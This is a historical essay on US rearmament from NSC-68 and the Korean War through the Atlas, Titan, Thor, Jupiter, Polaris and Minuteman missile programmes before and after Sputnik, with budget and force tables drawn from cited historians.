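The Soviet test produced NSC-68. On 5 January 1950 the National Security Council ordered a review of American commitments and military power. Poole traces this order to both the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China. On 31 January Truman replaced it with his own order, which mentioned only Soviet bombs. China alone might have led to a review, but probably not to one organized around the date when Soviet bombers could devastate American cities.

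Nitze's group of State and Defence Department officials wrote NSC-68 in six weeks. Major General Truman Landon, who represented the Joint Chiefs, began with hopeful assumptions about the military balance that fitted the existing budget. When the State Department's planners took a darker view, he and his colleagues dropped both the assumptions and the budget limits. They needed little persuading, because most of the chiefs already wanted more money and another department was now willing to ask for it.

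NSC-68 argues that the Soviet Union wants to dominate the world and sees the United States as the only obstacle. In its account, the Soviets have 175 divisions and could overrun most of Western Europe at once. American atomic bombs have so far offset this advantage, but the CIA expects the Soviets to have 200 bombs of their own by mid-1954, enough to devastate the British Isles and do severe damage to parts of North America. The paper adds that the gap in ready forces is growing because the Soviet Union devotes about twice as large a share of its output to military purposes as the United States does.

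NSC-68 then considers four courses and recommends the last. Continuing present programmes would mean a relative decline and a gradual retreat from Europe and Asia. Isolation would leave the United States to give in or fight alone. A preventive war would be morally repugnant, and the United States could not win it quickly. The fourth course is a rapid buildup by the United States and its allies. According to Ojserkis, NSC-68 was new in demanding conventional forces, meaning armies, ships and aircraft for non-nuclear war, strong enough to surpass the Soviet ones. Kennan thought economic aid and diplomacy would be enough, while Truman, Johnson and most of Congress were content to rely on the atomic bomb.

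In NSC-68's argument, the Soviet test made the bomb a less reliable substitute for soldiers and provided a deadline of 1954. Without the test, Nitze could still have complained about the size of the Red Army, as others had for years, but he would have had no basis for that deadline.

Nitze deliberately left a spending figure out of NSC-68. Truman's order had not asked for costs, but the group agreed among themselves that military spending should rise from $13 billion a year to $35 billion or even $50 billion. At a seminar in 1953, after he had left office, Nitze said that with a number like that in the paper, "we never would have gotten the concurrences". The biography *America's Cold Warrior* quotes his remarks.

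Johnson nearly withheld his endorsement of NSC-68. On 22 March he came to Nitze's conference room for a briefing on the draft and said he disliked attending meetings on papers he had not had a chance to read. Then, as Acheson remembered it, he brought his chair legs down on the floor and his fist down on the table. He refused to hear the conclusions, and the meeting ended after fourteen minutes. Nitze spent the rest of the month collecting signatures at the Pentagon while Johnson was at a conference in The Hague. By the time Johnson returned to the paper, his own service chiefs had endorsed it. He then endorsed it too, since it did not commit him to any particular sum.

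These signatures are weak evidence that the Soviet test had converted the government to rearmament. The signatories agreed that the danger was grave and that the country should do more, but Nitze had made sure that nobody had to say how much more. He and Acheson still behaved as if they had people to persuade. Acheson later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that a decision could be made and carried out. According to S. Nelson Drew's introduction to *Forging the Strategy of Containment* (1994), the drafting group also discussed bringing in private citizens to put its message to the public in what it called "Hemingway sentences."

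### Truman asks what it will cost

Truman asked the National Security Council for a cost estimate on 12 April. He said he would not "buy a pig in a poke". Ojserkis writes that Truman had signed NSC-68 on 11 April, which in theory made it policy, while Poole writes that he withheld approval. Poole's version fits the later record better, since the council did not formally adopt the paper's conclusions until the end of September.

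The committee costing the programme aimed to have rough estimates by 1 August, and Johnson planned to decide in mid-November what was feasible. Ojserkis reads this slow timetable as a sign that Truman, who was famous for quick decisions, did not want to make this one. That may read too much into the timetable, since costing a rearmament programme does take months. But other evidence also suggests reluctance. On 23 May Truman told Frederick Lawton, the budget director, to keep raising questions about the programme, and said it "definitely was not as large in scope" as some people thought. Two days later Johnson told his staff that the NSC-68 studies should not interfere with the FY1952 budget.

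In comments on NSC-68, the Council of Economic Advisers thought the country could afford substantial new programmes without seriously damaging living standards, though it doubted that Congress and the public would believe this. The Budget Bureau accepted that there was a case for stronger forces but denied that the Soviet Union was close to military superiority. It mainly complained that Nitze's group had neglected the poverty and land hunger that made communism attractive in poor countries, and had drawn no lesson from the defeat in China.

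Some departments sent in early estimates. The State Department wanted military aid to Western Europe to average $2.5 billion a year, up from $1 billion, and the agency responsible for mobilization outlined a civil defence programme that would cost $3.6 billion a year by 1954. The main military estimate was still missing when Nitze went on holiday on 7 June, and he was camping in Canada when North Korea invaded the South.

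### The money after 25 June

Truman dropped the $13 billion ceiling in early July. In less than four weeks he and Johnson raised the authorized strength of the armed forces from 1.5 million to 2.1 million. On 24 July Truman asked Congress for another $10.5 billion, nearly as much as the services' whole budget for the year, and on 4 August he asked for $1.2 billion more. Congress passed the two requests together in September with small additions.

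The Korean War changed minds in two ways. Officials took the invasion as evidence that the Soviet Union would let its allies start wars, whereas the atomic test had been evidence only of Soviet capability. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in July that Communist willingness to use arms was "a fundamental change". The fighting also exposed the state of the American army. The first troops to arrive fired old 75-millimetre shells that burst harmlessly against the North Koreans' Soviet tanks. The 24th Infantry Division entered Korea on 1 July with 16,000 men and had 8,660 three weeks later.

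It is easy to find officials who changed their minds about an arms buildup after the Korean War began, but not after the Soviet test. Truman was the most important. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading Soviet experts, had doubted Nitze's view of the Soviet Union, but by 13 July he was recommending a rapid buildup of troops and arms production. Johnson grudgingly accepted the buildup on Truman's orders and lost his job in September.

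On 27 July Truman asked the National Security Council to finish its work on NSC-68 by 1 September and to project the country's programmes four or five years ahead. The costed version, NSC-68/1, appeared on 21 September and proposed $54 billion in new commitments for the armed forces in FY1951 and about $44 billion in each of the next three years. The planners assumed the Korean War would end during FY1951 and said its end would not appreciably change their figures. On 29 September the council adopted the conclusions of NSC-68 as policy for the next four or five years, and Truman signed the next day. The costs needed more study, but the programmes were to begin as soon as feasible.

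By then American troops had landed at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, and were winning. It is hard to explain why the government approved a long rearmament at that point if it was only paying for the war or panicking over a defeat.

The plans still followed the news from the front. Poole gives the successive goals for the forces that the services were to have by mid-1952:

| Date of plan | Situation in Korea | Army divisions | Major warships | Air Force wings |
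|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1950 | War just begun; plan not yet adjusted for it | 10 | 281 | 58 |
| 22 September 1950 | After the Inchon landing | 18 | 354 | 78 |
| 19 November 1950 | Victory apparently near | 16 | 340 | 84 |
| 14 December 1950 | After the main Chinese attack | 18 | 397 | 95 |

In November, when the war seemed almost over, the chiefs trimmed most of their goals, and the Budget Bureau cut the next supplementary request from about $20 billion to $10.9 billion. Then China attacked in force. On 1 December Truman asked Congress for $16.8 billion, which he said was partly for Korea and partly to make the forces readier for action elsewhere (Truman Library, 1950). Two weeks later he approved NSC-68/4, which brought the targets for 1954 forward to mid-1952.

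In November, planners still expected to ask for almost $40 billion for FY1952, about three times the pre-war ceiling. That figure is a rough guide to what the budget would have been if the war had ended that autumn. Congress eventually voted nearly $57 billion, so the Chinese attack probably added about $17 billion to that year's budget, though the government would otherwise have requested part of that money later.

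### Why the totals differ

Congress built up the FY1951 defence budget in four stages. The regular act, signed on 6 September 1950, gave the Defence Department $14.7 billion, and supplementary acts added $11.7 billion in September, $16.8 billion in January 1951 and $6.4 billion in May. Together the acts come to between $49 billion and $50 billion, somewhat more than the usual total of $48.2 billion, but the difference is too small to affect any argument about causes.

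Larger figures generally belong to another year or include other things:

| Amount | Fiscal year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $28.1 billion | 1951 | Outlays on the armed forces, as planners forecast them in September 1950 |
| $48.2 billion | 1951 | Defence Department appropriations |
| $54.0 billion | 1951 | New commitments for the armed forces that NSC-68/1 proposed |
| $56.9 billion | 1952 | The main defence appropriation, signed in October 1951 |
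| $60 billion | 1952 | Truman's preliminary estimate of January 1951 |
| About $61 billion | 1952 | The main appropriation plus military construction |

The Council on Foreign Relations' figure of $58 billion for FY1951 is therefore too high even for what Congress appropriated to the Defence Department. Adding that year's $5.2 billion in military aid still leaves the total below $58 billion, which looks more like a figure for FY1952.

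The fairest way to judge the Korean War's effect on the defence budget is to compare spending authority. Truman sought $13.1 billion for defence in January 1950, and Congress had granted $48.2 billion by the end of May 1951. Actual spending followed slowly. In January 1951 the Army's chief of staff expected the programme to take 18 months to have its full effect. A 1952 report in the State Department's published records put military deliveries and construction at $2.4 billion a month in March of that year and projected a rise to $3.5 billion a month towards the end of FY1953.

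### What the money bought

Between 30 June 1950 and 30 June 1951, the Army grew from 10 divisions to 18, the Navy from 238 major warships to 342, and the Air Force from 48 wings to 87. The number of people in uniform more than doubled, from about 1.45 million to 3.24 million. But three of the divisions were below strength, and the Air Force would reach its target of 95 wings in 1952 well before it had modern aircraft for them.

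The Army, which had been losing budget battles to the Air Force, did best at first, getting $9.2 billion in the December request, twice the Air Force's share and three times the Navy's. This was in line with NSC-68's argument for conventional strength, but an infantry war would have had the same effect without NSC-68. In FY1952 the Air Force took the largest share again. Much of the money also went into machine tools, production lines and research, because the government wanted to be able to arm quickly in a later war.

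Much of the buildup was for Europe. On 9 September 1950, while American troops were still confined to a corner of South Korea, Truman announced that he would send more forces to Europe. The United States had kept little more than occupation troops there, but four American divisions eventually served under a new NATO command. Congress added $4 billion in military aid for FY1951, $3.5 billion of it for Western Europe. In August, American officials in Germany had reported that it would take three Allied divisions to defeat East Germany's paramilitary police alone, not counting the Soviet army. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in Korea, complained that he could get only a trickle of soldiers because Washington said it needed them in Germany.

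Ojserkis builds his case on this pattern. He dates the decision to rearm to between 25 June and 19 September 1950, credits it to Truman more than to the military, and explains it by Soviet superiority in central Europe. The United States spent $116.9 billion on national security from mid-1950 to mid-1953, and he attributes only $40 billion to $50 billion of that to the direct cost of the Korean War. When he writes that the threat in Europe mattered and "not the war in Korea", he is referring to the purpose of the buildup. He doubts that it would have happened without the war, since Truman had cut the budget even though Soviet divisions had been in Germany since 1945.

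His dates hold up fairly well, since the July requests, the troops for Europe and the costed programme all fall before or very near 19 September. He is less convincing in saying that the Chinese attack changed the buildup's completion date but not its scope. The number of air wings planned for mid-1952 rose from 84 to 95, and some of the extra cost was for more forces as well as a faster buildup.

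### Would spending have risen anyway?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington makes the best case that it would have, though Ojserkis, who reports his view, disputes it. Huntington thought that by the spring of 1950 the administration had two defence policies, a public one in the $13 billion budget and a private one in NSC-68. In his account, Truman believed in the private policy but thought it politically impossible, and the Korean War removed the obstacle. The handshake with Johnson and the $350 million request would both fit this. Fordham takes a similar view.

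Truman was often stingier than Congress. He held back money it had already voted for the Air Force and looked for another half a billion dollars to cut. He would have had no reason to do either if he had secretly wanted a buildup but feared that Congress would refuse. That theory also doesn't explain why he told his budget director in private that the programme was smaller than people supposed. He might have changed his mind once the estimates arrived in the autumn, but the record before 25 June contains no sign that he already had.

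Without the Korean War, any increase would have been much smaller. Before the war, the committee costing NSC-68 was considering an increase of about $3 billion a year, according to the historian Samuel Wells, whom Ojserkis cites. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the Navy, proposed forces for 1954 that he priced at $15.3 billion. Both figures are far below Nitze's $35 billion to $50 billion, and Ojserkis doubts that Truman would have accepted even the $3 billion. The Soviet test and NSC-68 alone might have raised defence spending by about a fifth over a few years, whereas annual appropriations actually rose by more than $30 billion.

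Truman's later statements about the buildup are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In July 1951 he told Congress that the decision to spend more should and would have come without the war, "though no doubt in smaller measure". Truce talks had just begun in Korea, and he had a $56 billion request before a Congress that might be tempted to relax, so he had every reason to say that the buildup did not depend on the fighting. The statement may be true, but if "smaller measure" means $3 billion instead of $30 billion, the war still accounted for nearly all of the increase. In January 1953, days before leaving office, he told a journalist that without Stalin's mistake in Korea the United States would have "completely disarmed", as it had after the First World War. That was an overstatement. Nobody was planning to disarm in the spring of 1950, when Truman planned to hold the defence budget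 at about $12 billion or $13 billion. The budget papers from those months are better evidence than either of his later statements.

Acheson's testimony is more useful because it goes against his own interest. He had sponsored NSC-68 and called it one of the great documents of American history, so he had good reason to claim that it had produced the buildup. The remark that Korea "saved us" is often attributed to him, but in his memoirs he wrote more carefully that it was doubtful whether anything like the later buildup could have happened if the Russians had not been "stupid enough" to instigate the attack. Bohlen went further, writing that there had been "absolutely no chance" of Congress adopting such increases in peacetime. He had been sceptical of Nitze's views from the start, however, and probably found it easy to conclude that NSC-68 would have failed by itself.

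Jervis uses the same sequence to argue against theories that explain the Cold War's high military budgets by the needs of the American economy, or by a world with only two great powers, each bound to arm against the other. He argues that both conditions existed before June 1950 without producing high budgets. Large defence spending, commitments around the world and a NATO with a real army all followed the outbreak of the Korean War.

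His claim that no substitute event was in sight is more open to challenge, since nobody in May 1950 had Korea in sight either. In July officials worried about attacks on Yugoslavia or Iran and about the East German paramilitaries. None of these attacks came, perhaps partly because the United States rearmed. Ojserkis allows for a substitute when he writes that the buildup needed the Korean War "or an incident similar to it". The record suggests that another Soviet atomic test is a weak candidate, because the first one had left the budget ceiling in place for ten months. An open attack across a border by a Soviet ally is a much stronger one, especially if it drew in American troops and showed how badly equipped they were.

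The Soviet test still influenced what Truman bought once he was willing to pay. When he asked his advisers in July 1950 to plan beyond the war in Korea, he sent them back to NSC-68, which he had ordered because of the Soviet bomb. Fear of the growing Soviet stockpile continued to set the timetable. In August 1951, with truce talks under way, the National Security Council concluded that the Soviets would probably have 200 bombs by mid-1953, a year earlier than NSC-68 had forecast, and urged the departments to speed up.

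## Missile programme records: how Atlas got top priority before Sputnik

Some of the extra money that Congress voted during the Korean War went to Atlas, a long-range rocket the Air Force had dropped in 1947. By the time Sputnik flew, Atlas had held the Defence Department's highest priority for two years, and four other large ballistic missiles were also in development. Sputnik therefore cannot have started the American missile programme. The government's commitment in 1954 and 1955 is harder to explain, and by the summer of 1957 it was weaker than Atlas's top priority suggests.

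### A rocket dropped and revived

In April 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force the next year, hired the aircraft maker Convair to study long-range missiles and build ten test rockets under the name MX-774. The chief designer, a Belgian émigré named Karel Bossart, saved weight by using the fuel tank walls as the rocket's body and keeping them stiff with internal pressure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009), the contract ended three months before the first planned launch. Budgets were falling, and the Air Force preferred winged missiles, which fly like pilotless aircraft. Bossart still launched three rockets with leftover money. All three failed in flight, but he learned enough to reuse most of his ideas in Atlas.

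In December 1950 RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, reported that better engines and guidance had made a long-range rocket feasible. The Air Force signed a new contract with Convair on 23 January 1951. Neufeld (1990), in the Air Force's official history of its ballistic missiles, traces the money to the supplementary budgets of the Korean War. But the war also held Atlas back. York, by then the Pentagon's head of research, told the National Security Council (1960) that the wartime government gave priority only to missiles that could be ready by 1954, which ruled out Atlas.

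The Air Force wanted Atlas to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and to land half its shots within 1,500 feet of the target. The Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)* reports that Convair's design was 160 feet tall. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the programme, estimated that an ICBM of 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Some Air Force leaders doubted it would be ready within ten years. Over four years the Pentagon spent more than $450 million on two winged missiles, Snark and Navaho, and $26.2 million on the ICBM.

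### A lighter bomb and a smaller rocket

Mike, the hydrogen device tested in November 1952, weighed 82 tons, far too much for any rocket. In March 1953 Teller and John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the government on weapons, told an Air Force meeting in Alabama that by 1960 they expected a one-megaton hydrogen bomb weighing less than a ton. Schriever, then a colonel, had come to the meeting to talk about a bomber. In May he went to Princeton to hear von Neumann confirm the forecast. Twelve days later Trevor Gardner, the new Air Force secretary's assistant for research, made the same trip. Gardner then set up a committee of scientists, chaired by von Neumann, which reported on 10 February 1954.

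A rocket has to lift its warhead as well as the fuel, tanks and engines needed to carry it, so every pound cut from the warhead saves many pounds in the rest of the missile. The committee expected a warhead of 1,500 pounds. In a report the same week, RAND calculated that reducing the warhead from the planned 3,000 pounds to 1,500 would make the missile 40 per cent smaller. RAND thought the country could have a working weapon before 1960, five years ahead of the existing schedule. Atlas as built had three engines and weighed about a quarter of a million pounds.

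The hydrogen bomb also reduced the accuracy a missile needed, because it destroyed a wider area. The committee relaxed the requirement from 1,500 feet to at least two nautical miles and probably three, which was more than the extra blast alone would justify. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power. A warhead 50 times as powerful as the atomic one first planned for Atlas would therefore do the same damage about 3.7 times as far away, which would justify relaxing the requirement to roughly one mile. The old requirement was probably too strict to begin with. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie thinks so, and suggests that the Air Force's preference for bombers may have been part of the reason.

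Heat was another obstacle, because a warhead re-entering the atmosphere at such speeds gets hot enough to melt. The slender, pointed shapes that engineers had favoured made this worse. In 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, proposed a blunt nose, which would push a shock wave ahead of it that would carry much of the heat away. Hugh Dryden, the head of Allen's agency, said in 1957 that the blunt nose and the light hydrogen bomb together had turned the ballistic missile from "a practical impossibility to a virtual certainty".

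Von Neumann's committee had relied on a forecast about the hydrogen bomb. The first proof came on 1 March 1954, three weeks after the committee's report, when a much lighter bomb exploded in the Pacific with nearly three times the expected force. On 11 March Gardner submitted a plan to spend $1.5 billion on Atlas over five years and have the first four missiles ready by mid-1958. The Air Force's top commanders accepted it that month, partly because they feared the Army would take over the ICBM if they refused. In May they made Atlas the Air Force's first development priority, more than three years before Sputnik.

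### Gainor's case against reading backwards

The historians Robert Perry and Edmund Beard, writing in the 1960s and 1970s, started from the belief, widespread after Sputnik, that the United States had lost a race to build the ICBM. They looked for someone to blame and settled on Air Force officers who loved bombers. Beard thought the delay ended when Eisenhower's appointees overruled them. Perry compared the officers to American naval officers who, around 1900, resisted a better way of aiming ships' guns until President Theodore Roosevelt stepped in.

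Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, argues that both men project the controversy of 1957 onto an earlier period, when it did not exist. In his account, the United States started when the hydrogen bomb made an ICBM worth building. This was not late, since the Soviet government approved its own first ICBM, the R-7, on 20 May 1954. He also rejects the comparison with naval gunnery, because the new aiming method already worked when officers resisted it, whereas in 1954 the ICBM was still five years from service.

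Gainor's best evidence is testimony from before Sputnik. In 1956 Schriever and another Air Force general, Donald Putt, told a Senate subcommittee that early atomic warheads had been too heavy and too weak to justify an ICBM. Both men had some reason to want a technical excuse for the Air Force's slow start, but they did not yet have a Soviet triumph to explain away. York gave much the same explanation at a meeting in 1960. The chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had sat on von Neumann's committee, recalled there that in the 1953 plans Atlas was still meant to carry a bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

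Beard's side can partly answer this argument, because the planned warhead had fallen from 8,000 pounds to 3,000 before the hydrogen bomb entered the plans. Lighter atomic bombs had therefore probably achieved much of the weight reduction already. A more eager Air Force might have started a year or two sooner, especially if it had questioned its accuracy requirement. But it would have been building a bigger missile with a much weaker warhead, and the guidance needed to make such a warhead useful did not exist. Gainor concludes that Atlas could have begun without Eisenhower's appointees but not, in the mid-1950s, without the hydrogen bomb, and he seems to be right about the missile the country actually built.

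The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 hastened the American hydrogen bomb. If the timing of Atlas depended on that bomb, as he argues, then the test probably brought Atlas forward too, and so contributed to the missile buildup.

### "Above all others"

The new warhead explains why the Air Force began in 1954, but not why Eisenhower ranked the ICBM above every other weapon in 1955. In autumn 1954 he had set up a panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the danger of surprise attack. In its February 1955 report, the panel asked the National Security Council to recognise the ICBM as a national effort "of highest priority". Gardner and Schriever briefed Eisenhower that summer, and Senators Clinton Anderson and Henry Jackson wrote to him urging a crash programme.

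The council met on 8 September, with Vice President Richard Nixon presiding. A detailed summary of the meeting (National Security Council, 1955) records a long argument over whether to order "all practicable speed" or "all possible speed". Donald Quarles, the new secretary of the Air Force, did not want to encourage people who would ask for another billion dollars to try out every idea. He also said that bombers were still more accurate than an ICBM and could deliver more destructive force, and that the missile was a back-up. On those grounds alone, the missile would hardly have deserved top priority.

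Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, made the strongest case for urgency. He said that nothing could do more damage to American foreign relations than a Soviet demonstration of an ICBM before the United States had one. He thought many allies would turn neutral if they stopped believing that the United States could protect them, and he wanted to try every technical approach, even if that was wasteful. Nixon was impressed and said the country should get an experimental missile and not wait for the finished weapon. Arthur Flemming, the director of defence mobilisation, warned that the programme could become "an intensely emotional political issue". Much of what these men described happened two years later, after Sputnik.

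The council kept the word "practicable", but the final order, NSC Action 1433, was stronger. Eisenhower approved it on 13 September. As reproduced in the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs*, the order directs the secretary of defence to proceed "with maximum urgency" and ranks ICBM research and development "above all others". Eisenhower still refused a crash programme modelled on the wartime bomb project. He thought going further would be panicky and might even cause delay.

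### What a priority was worth

Before the meeting, Bowie (1955) told Hoover in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* that Atlas had the "highest priority" rating, but that about 180 other defence projects were said to have it too. Clearance procedures had still seriously delayed the missile, and by one estimate, cutting through them could save a year or more.

Quarles explained that under the new order the secretary of defence could stop other programmes from interfering with the ICBM. Flemming, whose office controlled scarce resources, promised the Pentagon whatever it needed for the missile. In November 1955 the Pentagon also adopted a plan by Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official, that cut the number of authorities reviewing the programme from 42 to 10. One committee in the Air Force and one above it now made the decisions. The Air Force could also choose who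 built its missile bases and set the completion dates. Schriever had pushed for the change because, he later told Air & Space Forces Magazine, anyone who wants to move fast has to escape the red tape.

The ranking soon lost some of its exclusiveness. On 20 December 1955 Eisenhower gave equal priority to missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles. Nor did a high rank bring a fixed sum of money. The planning figures show how quickly the programme grew, although the later ones cover other missiles as well as Atlas:

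| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Four years in the early 1950s | $26.2 million | The ICBM |
| 1954 to 1959 | $1.5 billion | Gardner's plan for Atlas |
| FY1958 | $1.672 billion | The Air Force's ballistic missiles, as its missile office first proposed in September 1956 |
| FY1958 | $1.335 billion | The same programme after cuts in November 1956 |
| Each year, as a target set in mid-1957 | $1 billion | The strategic missiles of all the services |

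By 1960, according to York, the United States had spent or committed between $9 billion and $10 billion on long-range missiles, nearly all of it since 1953.

### "Known Soviet progress"

NSC Action 1433 cited "known Soviet progress in this field" as its reason for urgency. If that was the real reason, news of Soviet progress had already created by 1955 some of the urgency that people attribute to Sputnik.

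American officials knew very little about Soviet missile work, however. Gainor shows that their main informants were German rocket engineers whom the Soviets had taken east in 1946 and later kept apart from the Soviet programme. Intelligence reports of 1951 and 1952 wrongly credited the Soviets with a rocket engine twice as powerful as any American one. Von Neumann's committee admitted in 1954 that it had too little information to estimate Soviet progress on ICBMs. Yet the main justification it gave for going ahead was a possible Soviet lead, and von Neumann added a personal statement of "grave concern". In March 1957, eighteen months after Eisenhower approved the words "known Soviet progress", a national intelligence estimate conceded, "We have no direct evidence that the USSR is developing an ICBM." The word "known" was too strong in 1955, even if it referred to shorter-range Soviet rockets,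 which did exist.

The most definite news of Soviet progress was the test of a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. Neufeld lists it among the reasons Gardner came to think the Soviet threat mattered more than saving money. But Gardner had published a warning about possible Soviet missiles that March and had gone to see von Neumann in the spring, so the test gave him a better argument for a campaign he had already begun.

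The council meeting is better evidence that fear of the rival changed policy. Quarles wanted to limit the cost, and George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, began the meeting by asking whether an ICBM was superior to a bomber. Both accepted a priority ranking that, by Quarles's own account, the missile's military value did not yet justify. They were worried about what the Soviets might achieve and how the allies would react. Much of the policy change credited to Sputnik had therefore happened by September 1955, more because of suspicion about Soviet missiles than news of them. The suspicion was correct, since the Soviets had been developing the R-7 for more than a year.

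### The missiles of 1957 and the search for savings

By early October 1957 the Atlas project had grown into a family of missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) gives most of the dates for the Air Force's share:

| Missile | Purpose | Position on the eve of Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | First ICBM | Two test flights, both failures; four squadrons planned |
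| Titan | Second ICBM, as insurance against the failure of Atlas | Contract since October 1955; four squadrons planned |
| Thor | Air Force missile with a range of about 1,500 miles | First fully successful flight on 20 September, after at least three failures |
| Jupiter | Army rival to Thor | In development; future undecided |
| Polaris | Navy missile for submarines | In development with solid fuel |

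Polaris emerged in 1956, when designers realised that shrinking warheads would allow a missile less than half the size of Jupiter. They had also made progress with solid fuel, which is much safer than liquid fuel inside a submarine. Solid fuel later made possible the Minuteman, an ICBM that crews could launch at short notice. The Air Force did not get permission to develop the Minuteman until February 1958, so it is the only major American missile of the period that was not approved before Sputnik.

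The government was also trying to cut the cost of the missile programme. In December 1955 the Air Force planned to have 120 ICBMs at three bases by January 1960. Quarles then demanded what Neufeld calls a "Poor Man's" approach. In November 1956 the planners dropped 40 Atlas missiles and postponed completion to March 1961. Eisenhower approved the reduced plan in the spring of 1957, on condition that nobody built up larger stocks without consulting him again.

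In early July 1957 the council told Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, that missiles were costing too much. Wilson decided to limit missile spending to $1 billion a year, less than the Air Force's programme alone was costing. That month the Pentagon also approved a cut in overtime, from 13.8 per cent of hours worked to 8 per cent by the end of the year. At the start of August Wilson proposed to lower Titan's priority and suspend production of Thor and Jupiter, except for the missiles needed for testing. Atlas kept top priority, but he wanted to look for savings in its schedule and overtime too.

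Eisenhower agreed. The National Security Council minutes record his view that the real bottleneck was "thinking out the problems", not overtime. He had a point, because extra shifts do little for a missile that fails for reasons nobody yet understands. But lowering Titan's priority weakened the insurance against such a failure. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the meeting that he had no evidence of anything new or dramatic in the Soviet missile programme, about three weeks before the R-7 made its first successful flight.

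The reduced plans of August 1957 are the right starting point for measuring what Sputnik changed. Judging from the 1955 order alone, one would conclude that the ICBM already had everything it could need and that Sputnik had little to add. By the autumn of 1957 the planned force was a third smaller than the one planned in 1955, and the Pentagon was considering a schedule that would complete the Atlas squadrons in October 1961 and the Titan squadrons a year later. On 25 September the second Atlas failed shortly after launch.

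## Force and spending records after Sputnik, 1957 to 1961

On 5 October 1957, the day after Sputnik went into orbit, Charles Wilson approved the reduced Atlas and Titan schedule that the Pentagon had been considering. He left office three days later. According to Neufeld, Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, told Eisenhower that the existing missile plans were only "of historical interest". By the next spring the government had revised nearly all of them, but most of the changes were smaller than McElroy's remark suggests.

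### The forces, programme by programme

The table compares the plans that remained after the spending cuts of August 1957 with those in force at the end of April 1958. Most of the dates and squadron numbers come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and National Security Council records.

| Programme | Before Sputnik | By the end of April 1958 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 4 squadrons by October 1961 | 9 squadrons by July 1962 | Enlarged |
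| Titan | 4 squadrons by October 1962, at lowered priority | 4 squadrons, at top priority | Unchanged in size |
| Thor and Jupiter | 60 missiles; Pentagon choosing between the two types | 180 missiles, of both types | Enlarged |
| Polaris | First missiles in service in 1963 | First missiles in service in 1960 | Brought forward |
| Minuteman | No permission to develop it | Development under way | New |
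| Bomber alert and dispersal | Alert just beginning | 480 aircraft on 15-minute alert by mid-1961 | Enlarged |
| Radar to detect missiles | Three stations in outline | One station sped up, two on hold | Partly brought forward |
| People in uniform | Falling to 2.5 million | Falling to 2.5 million | Unchanged |

The extra Atlas squadrons raised the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 130. Of the 50 added missiles, 40 restored a cut the government had made in 1956, and only ten were new. The plans kept growing, to 13 Atlas squadrons by December 1959 and 14 Titan squadrons by early 1961. The U.S. Space Force counts 132 Atlas launchers in service at the end of 1962. The Air Force retired all of them between May 1964 and March 1965, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, so the newest served for little more than two years.

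The Thor and Jupiter missiles did the same job, and in August 1957 the Pentagon suspended production while a committee chose between them. In October William Holaday, who oversaw missiles at the Pentagon, told the National Security Council that it was too early to choose. Eisenhower agreed to continue both until one passed its tests. He also asked whether the Pentagon was still studying a crash programme modelled on the wartime bomb project, an idea he had rejected in 1955. On 27 November the Pentagon ordered both missiles into service, with four squadrons each. Air Force leaders protested at the waste, but Neufeld writes that political considerations overrode their objections. His account may be partial, since he wrote an Air Force history and Jupiter was the Army's missile, but it is hard to find a military reason for buying both.

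The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 363d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows how the total reached 180. In April 1958 Donald Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defence, asked for four more squadrons, partly to meet commitments to NATO. Eisenhower replied that they might be scrapping some of these missiles by 1960. Robert Cutler, his national security adviser, urged him to wait for at least one completely successful test flight. Eisenhower approved the increase anyway, but said it was not the austerity programme he would have liked. Herbert Hoover Jr. had warned in 1955 that a Soviet missile success would shake the allies. Reassuring them was now one reason to buy missiles that Eisenhower doubted he needed.

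The government got Polaris sooner by accepting a less capable missile. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* reports that in August 1957 the laboratory was designing the warhead to a 1963 deadline. After Sputnik, officials asked whether it could deliver several years earlier. McElroy told Eisenhower in November that accepting 85 per cent of the design performance would speed up the programme markedly. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* notes that an interim version with a shorter range went to sea in 1960, three years before the original deadline. Sputnik caused this acceleration. The Navy could probably have made the same compromise before October 1957, but it would have had to find the money during an economy drive.

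The government did not rush Minuteman, although it was a new missile. The Air Force got permission to develop it on 27 February 1958, and Congress raised its first appropriation from $50 million to $140 million, still short of the $210 million the Air Force wanted. Holaday doubted that the country needed so many kinds of missile at once, and he cut the programme that September. Minuteman did not get the highest national priority until September 1959. Since solid fuel was cheaper and safer to handle, the Air Force would almost certainly have wanted such a missile within a few years even without Sputnik.

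The Strategic Air Command (SAC) had begun keeping some of its long-range bombers on ground alert on 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik. Quarles expected to have 150 aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes by July 1958, 355 a year later, and 480, about a third of the force, by mid-1961. Spreading the bombers over more airfields went less well, and the Pentagon saw little promise in using other services' bases and commercial airports.

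The starting point for the radar is less certain because the dates come from a January 1958 list, which gave December 1960 for the long-range tracking radar at Thule, Greenland. By April the Pentagon expected the station to be working in mid-1960, at an extra cost of about $400 million. It reduced the planned stations in Alaska and Scotland to site surveys because all three would cost more than $1 billion and Thule alone would provide three-quarters of the coverage.

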